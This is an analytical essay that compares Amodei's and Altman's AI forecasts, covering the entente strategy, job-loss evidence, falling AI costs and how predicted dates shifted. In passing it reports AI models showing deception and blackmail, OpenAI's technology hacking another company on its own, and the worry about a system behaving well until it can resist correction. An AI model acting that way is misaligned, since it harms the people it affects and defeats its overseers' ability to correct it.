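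Amodei is also wary of assuming that progress leads to freedom. Francis Fukuyama wrote about the final triumph of liberal democracy in the 1990s, and American policymakers later expected free trade to liberalise China. Amodei points out that neither has happened. He concludes that people who want AI to support democracy will have to fight for that outcome.

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace in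 the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Amodei hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

Even if the coalition prevailed over rival countries, that wouldn't settle what happens inside each country. Amodei suggests it could provide information and AI services that autocracies couldn't block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how dissidents can break a dictator's hold on power. In democracies, AI might make court decisions more impartial and help people claim the public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and concedes they may be unrealistically utopian.

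### Objections to the entente, and the replies

Critics object that a race for military superiority would provoke the rival it is meant to contain. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which arms itself in response. The essay also questions why the United States should fear China's use of AI on its own population if China does not threaten other countries.

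The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, objects more fundamentally that the entente is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either reaches the finish, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so whoever built it first would probably lose control of it. He also argues that China would respond to an American sprint with its own, and both would cut corners on safety. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself.

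Tegmark would instead allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, as long as it met national safety standards. Companies could release AGI only with quantitative safety guarantees, similar to the requirement that a jet engine's failure rate be below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

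In the sequel, Amodei replies that stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable. He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement. He also fears what a country with powerful AI could do to one without it, and compares a war between them to one "between humans and mice". But he gives export controls a second purpose, since denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

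The buffer is a better answer to Tegmark than anything in the 2024 essay, which recommended "scaling quickly". It doesn't solve the security dilemma, because China could easily see the loss of chips as hostile. It would also help only if companies slowed down. Amodei wants common rules to manage the race between companies in democracies, but he admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. A lead in chips also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models, as the release of DeepSeek's R1 had already suggested.

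Amodei and Tegmark disagree about how likely it is that anyone could control powerful AI, a probability neither can measure. Amodei rejects arguments "from first principles" that AI is bound, or even likely, to turn against people, but he takes the risk seriously, partly because AI models have already shown deception and blackmail. One reader who replied to Tegmark thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei would put the chance of such rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. If that guess is right, a substantial risk of losing control might seem worth taking. A weakness of Tegmark's plan is that it relies on China's government coming to see uncontrolled AGI as a threat to itself.

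Amodei has since paid more attention to abuse by the coalition's own members. In the sequel he warns that democratic governments could turn AI against their citizens and that AI companies are a danger too. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was proposing a coalition whose members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned with the founders could join if they met its standards.

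### Work and meaning

Amodei thinks that if AI did everything better than people, how they would earn a living is a harder question than how they would find meaning. He notes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and that he enjoys swimming and video games although they produce nothing of economic value. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. In 2026 he added that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, which machines play better.

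Amodei expects people to remain useful in the short term. If AI does 90% of a job, a worker can spend all day on the other 10% and get ten times as much done. He thinks this would raise pay and create new jobs around the things AI can't do. But the argument depends on demand. If customers want only three times as much as before, a firm needs only 30% of its staff.

Amodei thinks people might still have work even if AI did every task better, because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each specialises in the work they give up least to do. Suppose an AI system is 100 times as good as a person at research and 10 times as good at bookkeeping. As long as chips are scarce, each hour it spends on bookkeeping is an hour it can't spend on much more valuable research, so it makes sense to pay people to do the bookkeeping. Amodei also expects people to keep an advantage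 in physical work for some time. He therefore thinks the human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past the point" at which powerful AI arrives.

Amodei doesn't expect comparative advantage to protect people's livelihoods indefinitely, because AI will eventually become too capable and too cheap. Once chips are plentiful, nobody will have to choose between using AI for research and using it for bookkeeping, and no employer will pay a person more than the AI would cost. In the sequel he adds that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even the small cost of dealing with a person could exceed what that person contributes. Comparative advantage might still leave people some paid work, but at wages too low to live on.

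Amodei leaves almost entirely open how the future economy would work. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He suggests that AI systems might run a capitalist economy and distribute resources to people according to some judgement derived from human values. The economy might also run on Whuffie, a reputation currency from science fiction, or people might stay economically valuable in a way nobody has foreseen. He says all of these have many possible problems.

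By June 2026 Amodei had made more specific proposals for the transition, which he described as ways to buy time. They included wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties responses to the unemployment rate, with wage insurance and training grants at 5% and expanded unemployment insurance at 10%.

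### Job losses: the forecast and the evidence

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He defended the jobs forecast in the sequel. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, he argued, but AI is improving at finance, consulting and law at once, so a graduate who can't enter one may struggle to enter the others. He also argued that AI companies find and fix their models' weaknesses quickly, which leaves fewer gaps for people to fill. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

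Amodei has variously spoken of AI wiping out, displacing and disrupting half of these jobs, though AI could disrupt a job without eliminating it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, notes that Amodei sounded milder in May 2026, when he said people would expand the 10% of a job that AI couldn't do. In June he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two statements are compatible, because since 2024 he has expected people to benefit at first and lose out later. The main change is that he now seems to expect the losses sooner.

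Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task.

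The latest figures are harder to interpret. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). A single month means little, since monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, but Amodei expects AI to cut jobs elsewhere. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

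Unemployment fell to 4.0% partly because the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reports that the economy may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a low rate is weaker evidence against Amodei's view than it would normally be. But the figures don't show that AI caused people to leave the labour force.

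McCrory's comparison may also miss the people Amodei is most worried about. Official statistics assign unemployed workers to the occupation they last held, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't assigned to one. Hiring may be a better measure for this group. Digital Applied (2026), in a guide for businesses, reports a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find work in the occupations most exposed to AI. The result is only marginally significant, but it is the 2026 evidence closest to Amodei's prediction.

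Slow adoption could explain why the effects are still so small. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that people use AI for only a fraction of the work it can do. Amodei accepts that adoption takes time, so he allows up to five years for the job losses even though he expects powerful AI sooner.

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 but did not say how likely each one was. The figures below come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

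| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little effect | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32.4% | Nearly 12% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10–20% unemployment. Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. Some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed. The model leaves out recessions, government responses and highly capable robots, so actual unemployment could be higher or lower than in its scenarios.

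Unemployment would have to rise six percentage points from its November 2026 level to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range by May 2030, when his five years end. Anton Korinek, one of the economists who built the model, told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities grow and how quickly businesses adopt them.

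## What does Altman predict, and on what grounds?

Altman thinks superintelligence could arrive by the early 2030s, and he expects that decade to bring abundant intelligence and energy. His main reason is that AI has improved predictably as companies have put more resources into it. He also thinks AI will increasingly help build its successors. His figure for how fast AI gets cheaper is roughly right, but he shows no calculation for any of his arrival dates, and he argues that the change will be gentle mostly by comparing it with the past.

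### What he claims, and how firmly

| Essay | Claim | His hedge | Support he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | "It is possible"; "it may take longer" | Past gains from scale, but no calculation of the date |
| "Reflections" | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | "We believe"; "we may see" | None for the year |
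| "Three Observations" | The cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year | "about" | One price comparison |
| "Three Observations" | By 2035, anyone can command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 | "should" | None directly, though the cost trend would imply something similar |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | Agents that do real cognitive work, 2025 | None; he reports it as fact | The change in how people write code |
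| "The Gentle Singularity" | Systems with novel insights, 2026 | "will likely" | None for the year |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | Robots that do real-world tasks, 2027 | "may" | None for the year |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | Abundant intelligence and energy, 2030s | None | Automated data centres for intelligence; nothing for energy |

Altman states his most distant prediction in the firmest language. He writes that robots "may" arrive in 2027, but that intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" in the 2030s. This prediction is also his vaguest, because he doesn't say how much energy, or at what price, would count as abundant.

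In "Reflections," Altman (2025) says that AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output, but a company could use agents all year without producing noticeably more. He is also "pretty confident" that everyone will see what OpenAI sees within the next few years. His best-known claim in the essay is that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but he gives no date or argument for it. He mentions new models that can do complex reasoning, which are at least relevant, and the growth in ChatGPT's users, which is weak evidence that OpenAI can build AGI.

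He doesn't explain the sequence he predicts for 2025, 2026 and 2027 either. The order, with office work first and physical work last, fits an observation he made in 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2. He recalled that a decade earlier, most people had expected AI to take over physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and creative work last, if ever. It seemed to be happening in the opposite order, which he called a reminder that predictions about AI are very difficult to make. He presumably based the specific years on what he had seen inside OpenAI. That could be good evidence, but his readers can't check it.

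In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a response to the June 2025 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the sequence bold, but adds that this depends on the word "may" and on what Altman means by "novel insights" and "tasks in the real world". "Novel insights" could include anything from a slightly faster way to multiply matrices to a new theory of gravity. "Tasks in the real world" could include work that factory robots were already doing decades before 2027.

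### How long is "a few thousand days"?

Two to three thousand days from publication means 2030 to 2032, but "a few" could stretch to five thousand, which would end in June 2038. The phrase therefore covers a range of at least eight years. Converted to years, the wait is between five and a half and nearly fourteen, which sounds much less imminent than "a few thousand days". The headline in Fortune, Morris's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024), made it sound sooner still by adding "just".

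Altman claims only that this timing is possible, though he says he is confident that superintelligence will arrive eventually. He would therefore not strictly be wrong if it came in 2045, but a reader who planned for the early 2030s would have good reason to feel misled.

### Does AI get ten times cheaper every year?

Altman's claim about cost is his easiest to check, because companies publish their prices. They charge by the token, usually a word or part of one, with separate rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. In *Three Observations*, Altman illustrates the tenfold yearly fall in cost with the price per token, which he says fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

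The published prices don't support that example. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. In July 2024, GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4o mini*, which is only a sixfold drop for reading and a fourfold drop for writing. Altman probably had in mind GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had just released at $0.15 and $0.60. GPT-4's prices were 200 and 100 times higher, and 150 is halfway between those figures.

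The smaller model is a fair comparison because it was roughly as good as GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reports a score of 82% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with about 86% for the original GPT-4. It also reports that people preferred the smaller model's chat answers to GPT-4's.

Even after correction, Altman's example shows a faster fall than his general rule of tenfold a year, since a 150-fold drop in 16 months is about 43-fold a year. Other estimates suggest that he was right to choose a more cautious figure for the rule.

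Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took the scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and measured how quickly the price of matching them fell. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* made a similar measurement for difficult programming problems. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracked list prices, whose median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The table shows these price changes as yearly rates.

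| What got cheaper | Yearly fall |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o, March 2023 to May 2024 | 3–5 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, March 2023 to July 2024 | 32–53 times |
| The median model on the market, 2023 to 2026 | About 4 times |
| GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions | 40 times |
| A fixed score on any of Epoch AI's six benchmarks | 9–900 times |
| A fixed score on hard coding tasks | About 64 times |

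The low figures come from comparisons that ignore quality. The median model of 2026 was far better than that of 2023, so a fourfold yearly fall in price understates how much cheaper a given ability became. When researchers compare models of equal ability, Altman's tenfold yearly fall is near the bottom of the range. The very fast declines are recent, though, and Epoch AI is less sure that they will last. The investment firm a16z also warned that the decline may slow, because it is unclear how much more developers can gain from some methods, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely.

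A more important limitation is that many buyers want the best AI available rather than a fixed level of it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, confirm that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but they also find that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. One of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-pro, cost $150 per million tokens read, five times GPT-4's price. Altman's rule is a good guide to when today's best AI will become cheap, but not to the price of the best AI available at any given time.

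The rule may also explain his claim about 2035. If the price falls tenfold every year for ten years, money that could buy AI equal to one human mind in 2025 would buy the equivalent of ten billion in 2035, more than the world's population of a little over eight billion. Altman doesn't say that he reached the claim this way, and the result is extremely sensitive to the rate. If the price fell fourfold each year, the same money would buy about a million minds. At the pace of Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, it would buy about a hundred. Epoch AI's data covered three years, so he is also extending the trend well beyond the period anyone had observed. And ten billion copies of one mind might be much less useful than eight billion different people, since the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

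In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman adds that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity, as building data centres becomes automated. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity in about 30,000 such queries. An agent that works for hours would use far more, but its electricity would still be very cheap. He says intelligence "too cheap to meter" is well within grasp, reusing a phrase from the early days of nuclear power. Nine months earlier, he had told Axios that the phrase was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration" (*Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024).

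### From scale to superintelligence

Altman starts by observing that deep learning gets predictably better with scale. He refers to real evidence for this but doesn't present it. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, and *Three Observations* describes these laws as accurate over many orders of magnitude. But the laws don't show how much scale superintelligence requires. To get from them to "a few thousand days", Altman would need to estimate that amount and how soon companies could pay for it, and he estimates neither.

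He also writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, three steps take a thousand times. Altman presents this as encouraging because more money reliably buys more intelligence, but it also means steeply diminishing returns.

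Whether companies keep paying therefore depends on what each step is worth. Altman says the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the one before but is worth only twice as much. The sixth step would then cost 100,000 times as much as the first and be worth 32 times as much, and investors would have stopped long before. If each step is worth more than ten times the last, they should keep going. Altman's prediction about investment thus depends heavily on his claim about value, for which he gives no evidence.

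Axios reported in 2024 that a significant number of technical experts thought OpenAI's scaling approach would not be enough without different kinds of machine learning. Altman had written that it is a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge, because deep learning works and "we will solve the remaining problems". This is only an assertion, but a sensible argument supports it. When a trend has continued past many predicted obstacles, there is some reason to expect it to continue past the next one. The term "deep learning" is also broad enough to include methods that nobody has invented yet, though that breadth makes the claim harder to refute.

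#### AI that helps to build AI

In "The Intelligence Age", Altman expected AI to help make better AI "at some point further down the road". Less than nine months later, in "The Gentle Singularity", he thought this had begun. He wrote that existing tools would help researchers find new insights and build better systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without help.

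Altman's evidence is that scientists say they are two or three times more productive than before AI. He doesn't name them or say how they measured it. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. Mowshowitz put the question to OpenAI's model o3-pro, which listed reasons why pay would lag, such as fixed contracts and institutional pay scales, and suggested a pay rise of perhaps 10%. That seems a good reply to Hanson, since few scientists are paid per discovery. But it doesn't strengthen the original claim, which relies on self-reports, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

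Altman's "larval" analogy suggests more than the evidence supports. A healthy larva grows into an adult by itself, whereas AI's contribution to research could level off when it reaches tasks it can't do. Altman also says progress would be quite different if AI did a decade's research in a year, or in a month, which is true by definition. Those would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times, but he doesn't say how likely either is or whether slow experiments would hold research back, as Amodei expects.

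#### Money, data centres and robots

Altman describes the growth of infrastructure as a "flywheel" in which AI creates economic value, which pays for data centres, which run more powerful AI. Part of this loop was visible when he wrote, since companies were already investing enormous sums in data centres. But they were investing on the basis of expected earnings, which may differ from what they actually earn. The loop keeps accelerating only if each round of spending brings in enough to finance a larger one, and he gives no figures to show that it will.

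Altman took the idea further in a September 2025 post, "Abundant Intelligence". He proposed a "factory" that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". He also suggested that with 10 gigawatts of compute, which the factory would produce in ten weeks, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer. He doesn't mention cell cultures or clinical trials, which Amodei had discussed at length before making his own forecast about cancer.

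The last loop is robots that build other robots, which Altman asserts "aren't that far off". He imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and that these then run the whole supply chain, from mining to trucking to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

A million robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, but only four million if it doubled every five years. Altman doesn't estimate the doubling time in the essay, so readers can't tell whether the loop would transform the 2030s or hardly affect them. The loop would also have to include nearly every task. If robots could do everything except maintain the machines that print chips, the number of people who can maintain those machines would limit all the other work.

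All of these loops need energy, and Altman gives no argument in the essay that energy will become abundant. He has long been optimistic about nuclear fusion and has invested in Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from it. In July 2022, he wrote that Helion was on pace in 2024 to get more energy out of fusion than it put in, and that its goal was electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Helion announced no such result in 2024. This late milestone is a reason to be cautious about his most confident prediction, half of which concerns energy, but it doesn't show that cheap fusion is impossible, and solar power might make energy abundant without fusion.

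### Would the change be gentle?

Altman's argument for a "gentle" change is mainly that it will come gradually enough for people to get used to it, rather than that it will do little harm. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that "some things will go really wrong", but he expects people to adapt.

Altman compares progress to an exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". This is true of exponentials. If an ability doubles every year, each year's gain equals everything gained before it, so the curve has no point where it suddenly bends upwards.

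However, the feedback loops described in the same essay would make progress faster than exponential. If AI shortened the doubling time from a year to a month, the curve ahead would look steeper than it did a few years earlier. A degree would still take three or four years, and a parliament would still need months to pass a law. Whether the change feels gentle depends on how fast it is compared with these processes, so even smooth progress could be too fast to keep up with.

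Altman offers some evidence from experience by asking readers to compare how outlandish something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how ordinary the five years since had felt. Mowshowitz replies that superintelligence would make the world strange only once someone had built it. He also thinks life still felt normal partly because most people hadn't yet learned what existing AI could do. Altman could answer that this delay makes change manageable because it gives society time to absorb each advance. That argument holds as long as people absorb each advance before the next one arrives.

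Mowshowitz also objects to Altman's reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. People did all of that in 1000 BCE, so it could remain true after almost any amount of change, provided that people are alive. Altman does say in the next paragraph that the decade will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". He may simply mean that what people value most will survive, but hoping for that isn't evidence that it will happen.

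#### Jobs and adaptation

Altman argues from history that people will adapt. He points to the Industrial Revolution, and imagines that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs are fake. He had made the same point in "The Intelligence Age", where he wrote that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Mowshowitz thinks the analogy fails because earlier machines were tools that let people do more, while superintelligence would be better than people at both old and new jobs. He adds that people can't adapt to some changes, because those changes kill them or deprive them of the resources they need to live or compete.

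Altman's best answer is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Chess, which Amodei also cites, partly supports him, since people still want to watch people play. Mowshowitz accepts that there will be an exception for things that don't count unless a human does them. The disagreement is about how many jobs this could provide. Teachers, nurses and performers might stay in demand for this reason, but few people care whether a human prepared their tax return, and only a tiny share of chess players make a living from the game.

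Altman also expects some people to "plug in" through brain–computer interfaces, and writes that "the merge happens slowly". Mowshowitz again makes a comparison with chess, where teams of people and computers briefly beat computers alone, until the people no longer added anything. The chess players had no interface that might have improved their abilities, but nobody has shown that one could improve a person enough to keep up with a superintelligence, so it is hard to give this difference much weight.

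Altman writes that a richer world could consider new policies, but he doesn't name any. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that he would. Mowshowitz offers the defence that some of these policies would require painful trade-offs, and that proposing them before they are clearly necessary invites attack without achieving anything. On this argument, it would be better to wait until society is richer and has superintelligent advice. Mowshowitz calls part of this a strong argument but sees a problem with waiting, because once the wealthy no longer depend on other people's work or cooperation, nothing would force them to agree to a new social contract. He still guesses that a very rich world would choose to treat its less fortunate members rather well.

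#### Safety

In the essay, Altman proposes to make AI safe by first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He describes solving alignment as guaranteeing that AI acts on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misaligned AI is social media feeds, which exploit people's short-term impulses. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds this example misleading. Engineers can at least make a feed pursue the goal their company chose, but Lifland's main worry is that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal at all.

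Mowshowitz complains that Altman says to "solve the alignment problem" without saying how. He also sees a conflict between the two parts of Altman's plan. If AI systems do what everyone collectively wants, it isn't clear how much freedom each user has to make them do something else. Altman answers that users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets, and that the world should start discussing those bounds soon. This is coherent in principle, since laws work in much the same way, but Altman doesn't suggest any bounds himself.

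Altman makes a better argument for a gentle transition in "Reflections", where he writes that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, learn from experience and give society time to adapt. Gradual release does let people correct mistakes before they grow, when the problems show up early and are recoverable. It would not help much with a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, the case that worries many alignment researchers.

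OpenAI has been more willing to discuss danger than Altman is in these essays. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Its *Our principles* (2026) describes a similarly bright future but says it "is not guaranteed", because a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence.

#### A more sympathetic reading

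James Pethokoukis, who writes about economics and technology, is "baseline sympathetic" to the idea of a gentle singularity. One reason he gives in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, is that important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. Altman hardly uses this argument. Pethokoukis is more doubtful about Altman's dates. In June 2025 he saw support for such a short timeline only in chief executives' statements and the amount of investment, and none in broad economic data, business adoption, or financial and prediction markets.

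Pethokoukis's reason for expecting a gentle transition is also a reason to doubt Altman's timetable. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, people will have decades to adjust, but the 2030s are unlikely to be wildly abundant. History gives much less reason to expect a gentle transition if AI spreads fast enough to transform the 2030s.

Altman could reply that AI systems may become very capable years before most businesses reorganise around them. In 2024 he wrote that most jobs would change "more slowly than most people think". Such a delay would explain the unremarkable economic data of 2025 without counting against his dates for agents, insights and robots, which concern what AI can do. This reply doesn't defend his claim about abundance. Energy and goods become abundant only after people have built and adopted a great deal, so that claim depends on AI spreading unusually fast. ChatGPT's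 growth to 300 million weekly users in about two years is weak evidence that it will, because opening a website is much easier than rebuilding a power grid.

#### What Altman has said since

Altman ended "The Gentle Singularity" by wishing that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own. By December he was describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", so he doesn't seem to use the word for any definite event.

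In the December interview, Altman also moved closer to his critics. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people is "not super-high". He wanted limits on its speed and extent, and thought governments would need to restrict how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, so that people could still understand it and predict what comes next. He found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", and didn't expect the limit to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too. In 2025 he had expected progress to keep accelerating and people to keep adapting, but he now thinks someone may have to slow progress down for them.

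## What do the dates commit their authors to, and have they moved?

Most of the dates in the six essays commit their authors to less than they seem to. Amodei still places powerful AI as little as one to two years away, although more than a year has passed since his essay, and Altman has changed which event he dates. Neither has fully explained the change. Anthropic restated Amodei's earliest date as the one it expected, and an outside researcher turned that statement into a checkable forecast.

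### What a checkable forecast needs

To check a forecast, a reader needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which is a test set in advance for whether the forecast came true. "There is a 70% chance that the airport's gauge will record at least 1 mm of rain tomorrow" has all four. "It may rain tomorrow" has no resolution rule, so people could argue about whether a few drops at midnight count, and no probability, so nobody can say how surprised the forecaster should be by a dry day.

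| Claim | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ("The Intelligence Age") | Not defined | "A few thousand days", possibly longer | "Possible" |
| Powerful AI ("Machines of Loving Grace") | A detailed list of abilities | 2026 at the earliest | "Could" |
| AI agents join the workforce ("Reflections") | Vague | 2025 | "May" |
| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things ("On DeepSeek and Export Controls") | Fairly clear | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" |
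| Price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year ("Three Observations") | Measurable | Every year | Altman presents it as an observed trend |
| Systems with novel insights ("The Gentle Singularity") | Vague | 2026 | "Will likely" |
| Robots do real-world tasks ("The Gentle Singularity") | Vague | 2027 | "May" |

None of these claims comes with a numerical probability or a rule for judging whether it came true. The claim about prices comes closest to being checkable, although the answer depends heavily on which models are compared.

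"As early as 2026" is an especially weak commitment. It would not be strictly false even if powerful AI hadn't arrived by 2040. Only an arrival before 2026 would clearly contradict it.

Amodei's "most likely" in the DeepSeek essay is firmer, but it could mean two things. He might think there is more than a 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive in 2026–2027, or only that it is more likely to arrive then than in any other two-year period. Someone who put 30% on 2026–2027 and spread the other 70% over the following twenty years could still truthfully call 2026–2027 the most likely time.

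Amodei and Altman were writing for general readers, and a precise percentage might have suggested knowledge they didn't have. Amodei had also said that the timing of powerful AI deserved a separate essay. These are reasonable grounds for leaving a percentage out of "Machines of Loving Grace", where the date matters little to most of the argument. They are weaker grounds for leaving it out of the DeepSeek essay and Anthropic's submission to the White House about five weeks later, which both used the date as a reason for the government to act.

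### How "could" became "expect"

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a summary on its website, the company gave a noticeably different date for powerful AI and attributed it to Amodei's essay.

| Where | Wording | What it implies about mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer | Powerful AI by then is possible |
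| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI by then is a serious possibility |
| Web post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI by then is more likely than not |

The web post turned "could" into "expect" and dropped "as soon as", so the earliest date became the expected one. It also narrowed the window from any time in 2027 to early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out the mismatch in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He found it strange that Anthropic credited the stronger claim to an essay in which Amodei hadn't made it.

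The submission's firmest sentence is "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration," whose term ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads this as perhaps an 80% chance of powerful AI by then, and thinks it could still be consistent with only about a 25% chance by early 2027. A simple calculation supports him: if Anthropic had spread an 80% probability evenly from October 2026 to January 2029, about 26% would fall before July 2027. That is roughly half of what "we expect" implies, so someone who read only the web post would get a much higher estimate than someone who read the whole submission.

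Anthropic also changed its description of the event. Amodei described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but Anthropic's submission required only abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners. The submission also left out two of his requirements, that the system can run as millions of copies and that each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed. It kept the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests that Anthropic still meant the same kind of system. But a single slow and expensive system could meet the submission's literal definition, and a weaker definition is more likely to be met by any given date.

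Greenblatt treats the prediction in the web post as Anthropic's official forecast rather than a careless summary of the essay. He notes that the company repeated it elsewhere and that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like it was still the company's view. He adds that he knew of nobody at Anthropic other than Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI that soon.

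### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt wanted to replace "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" with something people could observe. He worked out what a system that met Amodei's whole description would be able to do, and settled on three kinds of automation:

- It could do all or nearly all AI research and development. Without human help, it would advance AI at least about as fast as human researchers do.
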